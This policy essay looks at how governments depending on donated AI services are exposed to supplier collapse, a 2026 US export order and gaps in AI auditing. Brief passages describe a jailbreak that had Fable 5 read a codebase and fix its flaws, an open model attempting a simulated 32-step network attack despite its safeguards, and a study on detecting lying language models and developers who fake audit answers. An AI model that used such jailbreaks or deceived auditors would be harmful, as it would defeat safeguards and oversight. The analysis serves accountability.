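The Rwanda Development Board's *Government of Rwanda, Babyl partner to provide digital healthcare to all Rwandans* (2020) announced at the start of the partnership that Babyl's platform would over time compile electronic medical records for a large part of the population. Clinic staff could not see those records even while Babyl was running. Health workers interviewed by Humuza's team between October 2022 and January 2023 said they did not know what Babyl's doctors had prescribed or why they had referred a patient.

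Neither the government nor the company appears to have said who holds the records now. Researchers have worked with de-identified data from Babyl's consultations, so at least some of the data survived. But a nurse treating a former Babyl patient needs that patient's identifiable history, and it is unclear whether anyone can provide it.

Explanations of the closure differ. Humuza writes that the service halted "for system redesign" and points to donor-dependent financing and poor integration with clinics. *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa*, a scholarly review, attributes the closure to the parent company's finances, and the dates support this. Humuza's interviews ended more than six months before the collapse, so they cannot show that the weaknesses they describe caused it. Those weaknesses may explain why no buyer took over. Babyl's Rwandan accounts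 would show whether the insurer's payments covered the cost of a consultation, which an investor would have wanted to know.

Rwanda has since focused on e-Ubuzima, a national system for patient records. TechCabal's *Rwanda hopes to ditch paper health records by December with e-Ubuzima rollout* describes it as a locally built platform that shares patient data between public health facilities, with a target of ending paper records by the end of 2025. It doesn't directly replace Babyl, because it stores records and doesn't supply doctors. An article in a student magazine by Mulisa, Mutabazi and colleagues describes virtual consultations as still emerging, although one patient it quotes already consults a doctor by phone. The government has at least built its own system for patient records, the part of a service that is hardest to recover from a bankrupt company. If a new telephone service writes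 its notes into e-Ubuzima, clinics will keep them when the provider leaves.

### Suppliers that change their plans

A financially healthy company can also end or alter a service. AI companies retire old models, let free offers expire, and can set different conditions for new models. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required that customers' data be kept for 30 days to study attempts to get round the model's safeguards. A ministry that had promised patients that no outside company would store their questions would have had to break that promise or stay with an older model.

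A supplier may also decide that some customers cannot have a product. Anthropic limited an earlier model, Mythos, to a vetted group because it feared the model would make large cyberattacks easier. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (Gorsky, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency among the members and notes that no African government, operator or university was included. The security concern is serious, but African banks and ministries face attackers too, and they had no say in who would be first to receive a tool for finding weaknesses.

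### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. Export controls require companies to get permission before supplying certain goods or technology to foreigners. The directive told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

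Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its other models kept working.

The US government cited national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specifics, but the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. The technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It said that no model is likely to resist every jailbreak, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. The company accepted that government should be able to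 block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

This account comes from the company whose products the government had stopped, and the public has not seen the government's evidence in similar detail. The concern was plausible. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) cite Anthropic's report that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. If a model can do that, a gap in its safeguards matters more than it would in a weaker model.

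The government lifted the suspension on 1 July, 19 days after it began. Businesses and government users in allied countries had lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Nobody appears to have reported a public service that failed as a result. Fable 5 had been public for barely a week and only a few partners had Mythos 5, so few institutions depended on either, as Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, points out. The event is therefore evidence of how exposed customers are, but little evidence of how much damage a suspension would do. The older Claude models stayed available, so Rwanda's teachers and programmers could presumably carry on.

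If the order had instead covered every Claude model in 2028, after Rwandan clinics had spent two years sending their patients' questions to one of them, the clinics would have had to work without it for 19 days. Toluwani Akinniyi, a cybersecurity consultant, told the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay that many governments think they have acquired AI capability when they have only "temporary permission" to use somebody else's infrastructure.

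American customers also lost the two models in June, which gave both Anthropic and the government a strong reason to settle quickly. Next time, American customers may not be affected. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Once a supplier can separate its users that way, it can obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, and there will be less pressure to restore their access. Abdillahi sees a precedent in the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and American companies sold weakened versions of their security products abroad.

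### Why a server in Kigali may not help

A common proposal is to require AI companies to run their models on machines inside the country. The service would then still work if an undersea cable broke, and patients' data would stay within reach of local courts.

Local hosting gives much less protection against an order like the one in June. Abdillahi explains that US export control law generally applies to the technology and the company that owns it, wherever the server is. If Anthropic ran Claude for the health ministry in a Kigali data centre, it would still have to obey a directive from Washington, and it could switch the model off from its own offices. The June directive also depended on the user's nationality, and a Rwandan official is a foreign national under US rules whether the server is in Kigali or Virginia.

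Putting a local contractor between the ministry and the American company would not change this as long as the contractor needs the company's licence or servers. A model from another country may also be exposed if it runs on an American company's cloud. If a government requires local hosting, a supplier may decide that a small market is not worth a data centre and stay away. A ministry that wants protection from an export order has to check who owns the model and who can switch it off.

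### Chinese suppliers and open-weight models

A Chinese supplier is outside direct American control and often cheaper. Chinese firms already provide network equipment and other technology in many African countries, so officials know them. But a ministry that replaces an American supplier with a Chinese one depends on decisions in Beijing instead. Abdillahi adds that Chinese models come with content controls that suit the Chinese state, and that Chinese-built infrastructure has faced allegations of hidden access.

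Keeping both suppliers protects a ministry better than swapping one for the other. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being cut off in a given year, and the two events are unrelated. A ministry that uses only one faces a 5% risk of losing its supplier, while a ministry that can use both has a 0.25% chance (0.05 × 0.05) of losing both in the same year. In practice the events are related, because a quarrel between Washington and Beijing could lead either government to restrict companies or customers that deal with the other. The risk of losing both would therefore be higher than 0.25%, though probably still well below 5%.

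The ministry can keep its own copy of an open-weight model. No company or government can withdraw a file already on the ministry's disks, and if the ministry also owns the machines, nobody abroad can easily turn the model off. The history of encryption offers some support for this argument. Abdillahi attributes the breakdown of the American controls of the 1990s to the spread of open-source alternatives, European pressure and commercial demand.

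The best of these models are now strong. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the trained numbers that make up a model. In a test that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, British and American government testers had it carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It completed just over half the steps on average, while the best American models completed nearly nine in ten. Only one of its ten attempts reached the end. A ministry that wants letters summarised would notice a much smaller gap than these security tests suggest.

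At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes of memory, so just loading it requires at least 15 specialised chips with 192 gigabytes each. Africa has under 1% of the world's data centre capacity, according to Gorsky. A smaller open model can run on one machine and may be good enough for translation or drafting, but someone has to install it, secure it and keep it running.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so governments that worry about Fable 5 have reason to worry about open models too. Those governments could forbid companies to publish the next version or press other countries not to use it. A ministry would still have its existing copy, which would slowly fall behind, but that hardly matters for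 a fallback that only has to last a few weeks.

Governments could also negotiate guarantees of access. Abdillahi considers joint negotiation the most urgent step because the alternatives take years to build.

### A continuity test

A ministry can find out how exposed it is by working out how many days a service would last without its supplier, what fallback it would run on, and whose data it would use. It does not need to predict which supplier will go bankrupt or what the US government will do.

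For the number of days, let N be the number of cases that arrive each day and F the number staff can handle without the AI system. The backlog then grows by N − F a day. If the ministry can tolerate a backlog of B cases, the service lasts

D = B / (N − F) days.

Suppose a benefits office receives 600 claims a day and can let 1,500 pile up before people start to miss payments.

| Claims handled each day without the AI system | Growth of backlog per day | Days the service lasts | Would it have outlasted the 19 days of June 2026? |
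|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 5 | No |
| 450 | 150 | 10 | No |
| 540 | 60 | 25 | Yes |

The office should measure F instead of guessing it. It can close the AI accounts in one branch for a week, tell the staff to carry on, and count finished claims and mistakes. A one-week test will make the result look slightly better than it should, because people work harder during a drill and still remember how they did the job before. Repeating the test every year would show whether that knowledge is fading. A clinic running this test should be ready to switch the accounts back on if a patient is at risk.

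The ministry then compares D with the time it needs to replace the supplier. The US State Department changed its chatbot's model within days of the government dropping Anthropic, but the Pentagon took about seven months. If a tender takes 120 days and the service lasts 10, the ministry needs a second supplier under contract before the first one stops.

The fallback has to keep working through whatever event stops the main system. An older model from the same company would have been enough in June 2026, but it would not help if the company failed or if an order covered all its models. A second American supplier protects against bankruptcy but only partly against an export order. Paper forms and a telephone would work in either case, and they are enough for some services.

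To check whether a clinic has its own patient records, a nurse without a supplier account could try to open the last consultation of ten patients. If she can't, the clinic does not have its records, regardless of the agreement's terms. Babyl's partner clinics would have failed this check in 2022, when the service was still running.

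## Who has audited AI systems in poorer countries, and what they found

Few people have tried to find out whether AI systems in poorer countries give correct answers or treat people fairly. This takes more skill than finding out how many days a service would last without its supplier, which a ministry can do for itself. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments over ten years in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia combined. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the public sector.

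The Eticas Foundation, which published the paper, is the non-profit arm of Eticas, a company that sells AI audits. Galdon Clavell is also president of an international association of algorithm auditors. The authors urge funders to make independent evaluation a condition of funding, and Eticas would probably get some of that work. They disclose these ties. Much of their evidence comes from Eticas's own audits, so outsiders can check only what its clients agreed to publish.

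### How the count works

To count as an audit, a study had to be independent, examine one system in use or close to being used, and document its findings. Journalism, policy mapping and surveys of a country's readiness for AI did not count. By the strictest reading, only ten to fifteen studies qualify. The findings of this search are described but its method is not, and the total depends on how the studies are grouped. GobLab, a Chilean university laboratory, has assessed more than a dozen government models since 2021, and Eticas has assessed thirteen systems with the German aid agency GIZ. Together they cover more than twenty systems, so the total must count each series once or leave it out.

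The 234 algorithms come from a single region, and nobody knows how many are still running. The count of audits also excludes unpublished ones. But even if half of the 234 had stopped running and all twenty audits had covered the other half, about five in six of the systems in use would have had no published audit.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit of a system in use in sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean. In India they found three academic audits, all of commercial face or speech recognition services, which worked much worse on Indian faces and voices than on Western test sets. Two investigations in Argentina needed no help from the system's owner. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires used the published method of a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in Salta province to find faults in its training data. In the capital, the law allowed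 the police to use facial recognition only to look for listed fugitives. Experts who examined the system on a court's orders found searches for more than 15,000 people not on the list, and a judge declared the system unconstitutional.

### A model that scored 3.9 million children

The most detailed findings come from an audit that its commissioners never released. In 2019 and 2020, Eticas examined a model that a Latin American government used to identify children whose rights were at risk. Confidentiality obligations prevent Eticas from naming the country. The international institution that had paid for the system prompted the audit, and Eticas had broad access to the data. The model scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven administrative sources, including the census and school and criminal records. Every month it produced lists for local childhood offices in pilot municipalities,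 flagging children whose scores were in the top 5%.

The model's headline score was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.94. AUC measures how well a model ranks people. Here, it is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen child whom the state separated from their family than to a randomly chosen child whom it did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

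A model can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms if the event is rare. Only about 3 children in 1,000 were separated from their families. With an AUC of 0.94, a separated child ranks on average above 94% of the children who weren't separated. The model rates the other 6%, about 233,000 children, as more at risk.

At the threshold for alerts, Eticas found that the model detected 73% of cases. It did not publish the number of false alarms, but its figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen if the system sent alerts for the whole country:

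- alerts: 0.05 × 3,900,000 = 195,000
- actual cases: 0.003 × 3,900,000 = 11,700
- cases with an alert: 0.73 × 11,700 ≈ 8,500
- alerts per case found: 195,000 / 8,500 ≈ 23

| | Separated from family | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8,500 | 186,500 | 195,000 |
| No alert | 3,200 | 3,701,800 | 3,705,000 |
| Total | 11,700 | 3,888,300 | 3,900,000 |

Roughly one alert in 23 would be right. This is an estimate from rounded figures, not a finding of the audit. It assumes a true rate of 3 cases per 1,000. If the rate were 2.5, one alert in 27 would be right, and if it were 3.5, one in 20.

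Whether one correct alert in 23 is good enough depends on what the office does with an alert. If it sends someone to offer help, the model is useful, because random visits would find a case only about once in 333. If it investigates the parents, it investigates 22 other families for every case it finds. Caseworkers who have heard that the model is "94% accurate" may also stop worrying about a child without an alert, although 3,200 of the separated children would have had none.

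Eticas found a more basic fault. The model was supposed to find children whose rights were at risk, but it estimated the chance that a child would enter a protection programme involving separation. The model could predict this outcome better than the four other candidates. Many children suffer serious harm without entering such a programme, often because the agency has never heard of them, and the model was least likely to find those children.

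The developers had left indigenous status out of the model, but indigenous children still received higher risk predictions than other children. Leaving it out only made the difference harder to monitor. Children who were citizens were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to get a high-risk prediction, probably because many migrant children have no national identity number and barely appear in the records. The developers had also excluded 16- and 17-year-olds from training and testing, but the system scored them every month.

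Eticas delivered its report in March 2020 with a list of corrections. It does not know whether the government adopted any of them, but assumes the system is still running. Its anonymised summary came out more than six years later. The summary does not name the country, so parents there cannot use it to question their child's score.

### Audits with the developers' help

The Inter-American Development Bank published the audit it commissioned from Eticas in 2021. The audit covered Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is likely to get worse and that had by then processed 8.6 million patient visits. The developer supplied 2,874 hospital records. In these records, the model predicted nearly twice as many deaths as occurred, because it was designed to miss few real cases. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of the alerts for men were right, but only 39% of those for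 women were. The model also missed an unusually high share of real cases among women of that age, so Eticas recommended that hospitals warn their staff.

The thirteen assessments with GIZ took place between 2022 and 2026 in sub-Saharan Africa, Asia and the Pacific. They included a landslide warning system in Rwanda, coffee yield estimates from photographs in Uganda, and a chatbot for finding government services in Kenya. Development teams shared their code, data and models, and gave long interviews. Eticas calls these light-touch assessments, not audits. Most took place early in a system's life, when changes are easier to make. For the Ugandan coffee system, for example, Eticas advised including more women in the training data and removing farmers' names before any public release.

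One of the assessed systems is close to what a ministry might build with donated AI. It uses a language model to give farmers in Kenya and India advice drawn from approved documents. The team had tested its answers against prepared questions and had people review sensitive topics. But the team had no organised defence against users who try to manipulate the model through their messages, and no plan for responding when the AI goes wrong. It was also unclear which of the several organisations involved would be responsible if a farmer got bad advice.

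### Telangana's welfare system

The Indian state of Telangana has used Samagra Vedika, software from the Indian company Posidex, since 2016 to check who qualifies for welfare. The software combines records from as many as 30 government databases and decides which ones belong to the same person. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation carried out with Al Jazeera, found that one widow lost her subsidised food because the system had confused her husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. The state refused to give the journalists the source code or the data formats, saying the company had "rights over" them.

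Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that Amnesty International was also denied access to the system. Amnesty's own account (2024) differs slightly. It expected that it could not get the state's version, so it tried to test EntityMatch, the general Posidex product on which the system was based. It planned to submit invented records, including some true duplicates, and see which ones the software matched. After a year of work, the researchers gave up because access cost too much. Posidex did not reply when Amnesty sent it the findings. Amnesty published the audit design for others to use.

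The best evidence of errors came from rechecks ordered by a court. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court told the state to recheck 1.9 million food cards it had cancelled since 2016. By that July, officials had processed 205,734 of the 491,899 applications for a recheck and approved 15,471 of them, or 7.5%. The state had said the system linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in under 5% of cases.

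The 7.5% covers only people who applied, who were probably more likely to have been wrongly excluded than the rest. The 15,471 approvals come to 0.8% of all the cancelled cards, but some families with good cases must never have applied. Not every cancellation came from the algorithm, either. The recheck does show that the state had wrongly excluded thousands of families, which nobody had established from the software. The state's IT secretary said that departments had checked the system on samples and found very high accuracy, but the state has published no data to confirm this.

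Journalists met similar obstacles in the state of Haryana, where a family database had marked living people as dead and cut off their benefits. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) reports that they filed almost a hundred information requests and still could not get the code, which a private start-up had written. In July 2026 two Indian rights groups were still asking Telangana to audit Samagra Vedika and disclose how it works. By then the state was planning a single welfare card for every resident, with AI profiling, according to *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (The South First, 2026).

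### What changes with a donated general-purpose model

Telangana bought its software through an open tender, and none of these audits is known to have covered a model that a supplier gave to a government. A ministry with a free chatbot account can send in test cases and study the results, which Amnesty could not afford to do. But the model runs on the supplier's machines, and the supplier can change it the day after the audit.

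*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, disclose about such changes. All nine offer dated or numbered versions of their models. But many customers use a general name that points to the current version, and only two of the companies publish a list showing which version that is. The name "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten successive releases in nineteen months. No company gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in its published safety tests. One host, Replicate, labels each model with a code calculated from its contents, so the others could probably do something similar. One researcher did the scoring, although a colleague checked the evidence.

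A ministry can partly protect itself by choosing a model version identified by its date and repeating its test after every change. The test has to be large enough to detect a decline. If a chatbot answers 90% of 100 questions correctly, its true rate could easily be six points higher or lower. With 1,000 questions, the margin falls to about two points. Two doctors who each spend five minutes on every answer would each need about 83 hours, or two working weeks, to review 1,000 answers. A health ministry could manage that once or twice a year, but it would have to repeat the work for each language and take doctors away from patients.

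Some suppliers' terms of service might also hinder audits. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking (comparing models on a standard test). Cohere forbids it outright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI forbid customers to use their models to develop competing products, and a company could stretch that to cover benchmarking. These terms are unlikely to affect a ministry that checks its own chatbot, but they pose a greater risk to a university that wants to publish a comparison of several models.

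### Tests in local languages

Africa has more than 2,000 languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found only 57 of them in FLORES-200, a widely used multilingual test set, and models scored lower on African languages than on those of any other region. On one set of tasks, GPT-4.1 averaged 67% in 14 African languages and 81% in English. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones probably do better. Swahili and Kinyarwanda are among the 14, so ministries in Kenya and Rwanda have some results to start from. But the tasks are things like sorting texts by topic, and good scores don't show that a chatbot gives sound medical advice.

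Testing medical advice takes people who know both medicine and the language. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested two models on 30 health questions translated into five languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. Two medical experts per language marked each answer without knowing which model had written it. Both models did worse in Yoruba than in Swahili, but different experts marked each language, so part of the gap may come from stricter marking. Thirty questions are also too few to decide whether a clinic should use either model.

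The supplier often fills this gap. In its $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation, Anthropic provides credits for its Claude models, and the same team develops benchmarks and public health datasets. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million* reports that the partners will release farming benchmarks and African language data publicly, so that other companies can benefit too. That would help ministries that have no tests. But whoever writes a test decides which mistakes it can reveal, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn that many health and education services may end up relying on one company's model and benchmarks. A ministry could use the public benchmark and add a few hundred questions of its own that the supplier has never seen.

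### The African Union's headquarters

Testing a chatbot's answers also does not show where the questions go. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde, citing unnamed African Union sources, reported that computers at the organisation's headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years, until staff noticed in January 2017. China had paid for the building and most of its computer systems, which came from Huawei, according to New America's *What’s the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019). Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported that China's ambassador to the African Union called the report "preposterous and absurd", and the African Union also dismissed it, according to the South China Morning Post. CCDCOE's *African Union headquarters hack (2018)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited research centre, says that officials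 inspected the building and replaced the servers. An organisation could detect transfers like those alleged by monitoring the traffic leaving its own network. A ministry that uses a hosted chatbot cannot detect misuse that way, because its questions are supposed to go to the supplier's servers, and it cannot see what happens to them there.

### Outcomes or inside access

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the "black box" problem is largely a myth. In their experience, auditors need evidence of what happened to the people a model scored or advised, and seldom need its trained parameters. The Telangana recheck supports them, because officials found thousands of errors without seeing any code. So does the work of LibTech India, a group of researchers and engineers who have documented delayed wages using payment records they collect from government websites.

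*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) takes the opposite view for the most advanced models. Outsiders usually get only black-box access, meaning they can send the model questions and read its answers. The paper predicts that rigorous assessments will increasingly need access to the model's internals, its training data and the company's own test results.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much such access helps by training small programs to act as auditors. They varied what each program could see, how many answers it collected and how large it was. The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. Collecting more answers reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing program was reasonably large, while looking inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

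In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one question as its response to another. Auditors who saw only the final answers had an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Each group of answers looked plausible, and seeing more answers did not help. Seeing the model's internal calculations raised the AUC by about 0.19 on average.

The third task was to spot lies by four large language models. Auditors with access to one internal layer and 100 examples did slightly better than auditors with 3,000 examples and no inside access (0.92 against 0.90). But even with full access, auditors' average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not trained on. The first two tasks used tiny models that the researchers had made themselves, so their exact numbers would not carry over to a commercial chatbot.

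The results suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. To find out whether a chatbot gives worse advice in Kinyarwanda than in English, a ministry needs many answers and people who can mark them. Answers to test questions alone cannot show whether the supplier treats auditors differently from ordinary users. The ministry can reduce that risk by marking a random sample of real conversations, which the supplier cannot easily prepare for. To do so, it needs to keep its own records of the conversations and, if it also wants to measure outcomes, of what happened to each patient afterwards.

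Eticas's own work also shows the limits of outcome data. The auditors of the child-welfare model could learn from outcomes that it missed 27% of cases, but they needed to know how the developers had built it to learn that it predicted the wrong thing and scored teenagers it had never trained on. In Telangana, where nobody had that information, the court could restore people's cards but could not tell which errors came from bad records and which from the matching software.

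### Is the shortage one of money?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the lack of audits "is not, at root, a capacity problem but a funding problem". They expect people to acquire the skills once somebody pays for the work. Each of their projects happened because a development bank or agency chose to fund it. The Telangana investigation needed a grant and more than a year, according to Rebelo, and Amnesty's audit stopped over the price of the software. Governments also spend little on oversight. Brazil's AI plan allots oversight less than 0.5% of its roughly $4.25 billion, or at most about $21 million.

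The paper's evidence that audits are cheap is weaker. It gives no prices, and it attributes Eticas's low costs to several hundred earlier audits, which taught its staff where to look. That experience is a form of capacity that a new team in Kampala would lack. Eticas has published its method for the GIZ assessments, which should save such a team some of the learning.

One section of the paper, titled "State capacity as the binding constraint", notes that a landslide warning helps nobody unless someone can take it to the village. That example concerns a state's capacity to use AI, while the paper's thesis is about the capacity to audit it. But audits depend on state capacity in the same way, because faults remain unless an office can act on the findings.

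The child-welfare audit was funded and done well, but the institutions that commissioned it did not publish the report. The same happened to Eticas's audit of a national job-matching system, so two of Eticas's three full audits were never published. In Telangana, the state withheld the code and acted on the cancelled cards only when a court ordered it to.

Several of the paper's historical examples are about rules more than money. In 2005 medical journals began refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Among large publicly funded heart trials, the share with positive results fell from 57% before compulsory registration to 8% afterwards. Rules can also fail. New York City requires employers to audit hiring algorithms every year, but fewer than 5% of those covered published an audit.

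Kenya and Britain are hard to explain by money alone or skill alone. Kenya's Office of the Auditor-General has skilled auditors. It won a prize for the best performance audit in English-speaking Africa, for a study of a city development programme, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Kenya’s Audit Office wins award for best performance audit*. But its staff could not get access to the eCitizen platform. Britain had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024, but when Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people about AI in public services for *Fault Lines*, one said councils were "at the mercy of vendors". Interviewees also described a lack of staff with the right skills. These councils are short of money too, so the British case does not rule out funding as a cause, but it shows that having a large audit industry nearby is not enough.

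Isomorphic mimicry would also lead to dozens of national AI strategies and fewer than twenty audits, but so would a shortage of money. The GIZ assessments offer a way to test the funding thesis. GIZ paid for thirteen of them over four years, and the guide has been free to use since 2024. If funding builds capacity, teams in Uganda, Kenya or Ghana should by now have started using the guide to assess systems themselves. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not report any teams doing so.

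## Contract terms, open software and joint negotiation

Aid donors have spent decades trying to stop gifts from binding the recipient to a supplier. After the Second World War, rich countries commonly gave tied aid, such as money for a power station that could be spent only on turbines made in the donor country. The manufacturers could charge more because foreign firms could not bid. According to the OECD's *DAC Recommendation on Untying Official Development Assistance* (2001), tying can raise the cost of a project by as much as 15 to 30%. At 30%, $100 million of tied aid buys what about $77 million would buy in an open tender.

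The main donors in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, meet in its Development Assistance Committee. The committee dates from 1961, but its members did not agree until 2001 on a recommendation to let firms from almost any country bid for the contracts they fund in the poorest states. They have since extended the list of countries it covers, which includes Rwanda. The recommendation is not legally binding, so the committee relies on regular reports and a public notice board for contracts to monitor compliance.

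Donors report that they have largely complied with the OECD's recommendation to untie aid. They reported 87.1% of the aid it covers as untied in 2018, according to the OECD's *2020 Report on the DAC Recommendation on Untying ODA* (2020), and 91.5% in 2020. But firms in the donor's own country still won about half of the contracts by value in 2019 and 2020. According to Polity's *Strings still attached*, nine donors gave more than 80% of their untied contracts to firms at home, and suppliers in the poorest countries won only 11% of all such contracts. Rich countries have more large contractors, so their firms would win many contracts even in a fair contest, but that is a weak explanation for a share above 80%.

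The recommendation also leaves out food aid, humanitarian aid and stand-alone technical help, such as sending experts to train officials. This may partly explain why *Exposing Tied Aid*, by the European campaign network Eurodad, gives a higher figure for all aid. It reports that more than 16% of aid, about $175 billion, has been tied since 2012.

### Credits that only one company accepts

Free usage credits work like tied aid because a ministry can spend them with only one supplier. George (2026), in *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid*, accepts that the credits do not stop the ministry from using another company's model. But while they last, the ministry builds up data systems, working routines and running costs that make it harder to switch suppliers.

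Credits are worth less than their face value if a competitor is cheaper. If a ministry receives $1 million in credits for work that another company's model would do for $400,000, the credits save it $400,000. The ministry still gains, and because it pays nothing, it is not overcharged as a buyer of tied turbines was. But a chatbot needs the supplier's servers every day, far more often than a power station needs spare parts, so the ministry can remain tied to the supplier after the credits run out.

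The OECD's rule applies to governments that give aid, so it would not help here, where the donor is a company, sometimes with a private foundation. Even if a government paid for the AI training, the training might count as stand-alone technical help, which the rule excludes.

In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a four-year, $200 million partnership. Dastin reported for Reuters that Anthropic's half consists of staff support and Claude credits, while the foundation provides grants, programme design and expertise. At most half of the total is therefore tied to Anthropic. The foundation's grants could pay for another company's model, though neither partner has said whether recipients may use them that way.

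The partners promised to release farming tests and African language data. Anthropic also lists datasets of local crops and material for school tutoring, the first of which it planned to publish in 2026. If competitors use these to improve their models, a ministry will have more suppliers worth switching to. In the same announcement, Anthropic promises improvements to Claude for farming and connectors that give Claude direct access to other systems. The improvements will be available only in Claude, and a ministry could reuse the connectors only if other companies' models support the same technical standard.

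Public datasets don't help a ministry move its own prompts, records and integrations, so they reduce only part of the cost of leaving. Still, the promise shows that governments can influence these deals. Janet Zhou, a director at the foundation, told Reuters that the focus on public goods came partly from governments' fears about "proprietary lock-in and sovereignty".

In September the Gates Foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). It then brought together 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, to improve AI in neglected languages. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, reported that a secretariat would track members' promises, but that members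 had not settled how to run the coalition. Their statement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, calls for making "non-proprietary data open to every builder", so a company could presumably still keep any data it considers proprietary.

### Terms to ask for before signing

No government appears to have published an agreement on donated AI that sets out how the government can leave it. Sofi comes closest to a list of terms in a Tech Policy Press article, proposing disclosure, standard terms on prices and the withdrawal of models, and some outside review. The table below lists draft clauses to address the main gaps in the published agreements.

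| Term | Draft clause | Ability it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Price after the free period | For three years, the supplier will charge no more than its published price on the signing date or at the time, whichever is lower. This also covers any model that replaces the current one. | Switch: the ministry can take its time to leave without paying a premium |
| Notice | The supplier will give six months' notice before it changes or withdraws a model, and will keep the service running for six months if either side ends the agreement. | Switch; audit, because test results stay valid for longer |
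| Export | The ministry can download its documents, conversation records, prompts and settings at any time, in a format that other products can read. | Switch; audit, because reviewers need the records |
| Audit rights | The ministry, or anyone it appoints, may test the system, compare it with others and publish the results. | Audit; contest |
| Publication | Both sides will publish the agreement and every amendment within 30 days. | Contest |
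| Second supplier | The funder will set aside cash worth 5% of the gift, which the ministry will use to try another supplier on the same work. | Switch; contest |

The price clause would have limited the overcharge in the earlier example, where switching cost $900,000 and the supplier could charge $500,000 a year while a rival charged $200,000. If the published price were $250,000, the government would save up to $250,000 a year. Without the sentence on replacement models, the supplier could withdraw the old model and charge more for the new one.

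Six months' notice leaves time for a 120-day tender and two months of testing. The duty to keep the service running is the opposite of eCitizen's termination clause, which let the suppliers remove their systems. No clause would have prevented the June 2026 suspension, because a supplier cannot promise to disobey its own government.

When Uganda replaced its national identity system, the old database held unencrypted fingerprint and face images, many of them good enough for the new supplier's software to use. Because of this, Uganda did not have to recall millions of people to register again, according to Biometric Update's *Brownfield implementations represent MOSIP’s next wave of national digital IDs* (2026). A ministry can check that its own data is reusable by loading an export into a competitor's product once a year.

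Publishing the contract helps people outside the ministry, such as the members of Kenya's parliament who struggled to obtain the eCitizen support contract. It also lets other governments see what a supplier has agreed to elsewhere. If the supplier objects that other customers will ask for the same discount, the two sides could withhold that figure and publish everything else.

The trial of a second supplier would let the government measure the cost of leaving the first instead of guessing it. Five percent of a $1 million gift, or $50,000, should pay for running a few hundred test questions through another model and using it in one office for a month. Suppliers have the least reason to accept this clause because it helps a competitor, so the money would probably have to come from a foundation or aid agency. Funders could also require independent evaluation, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard urge.

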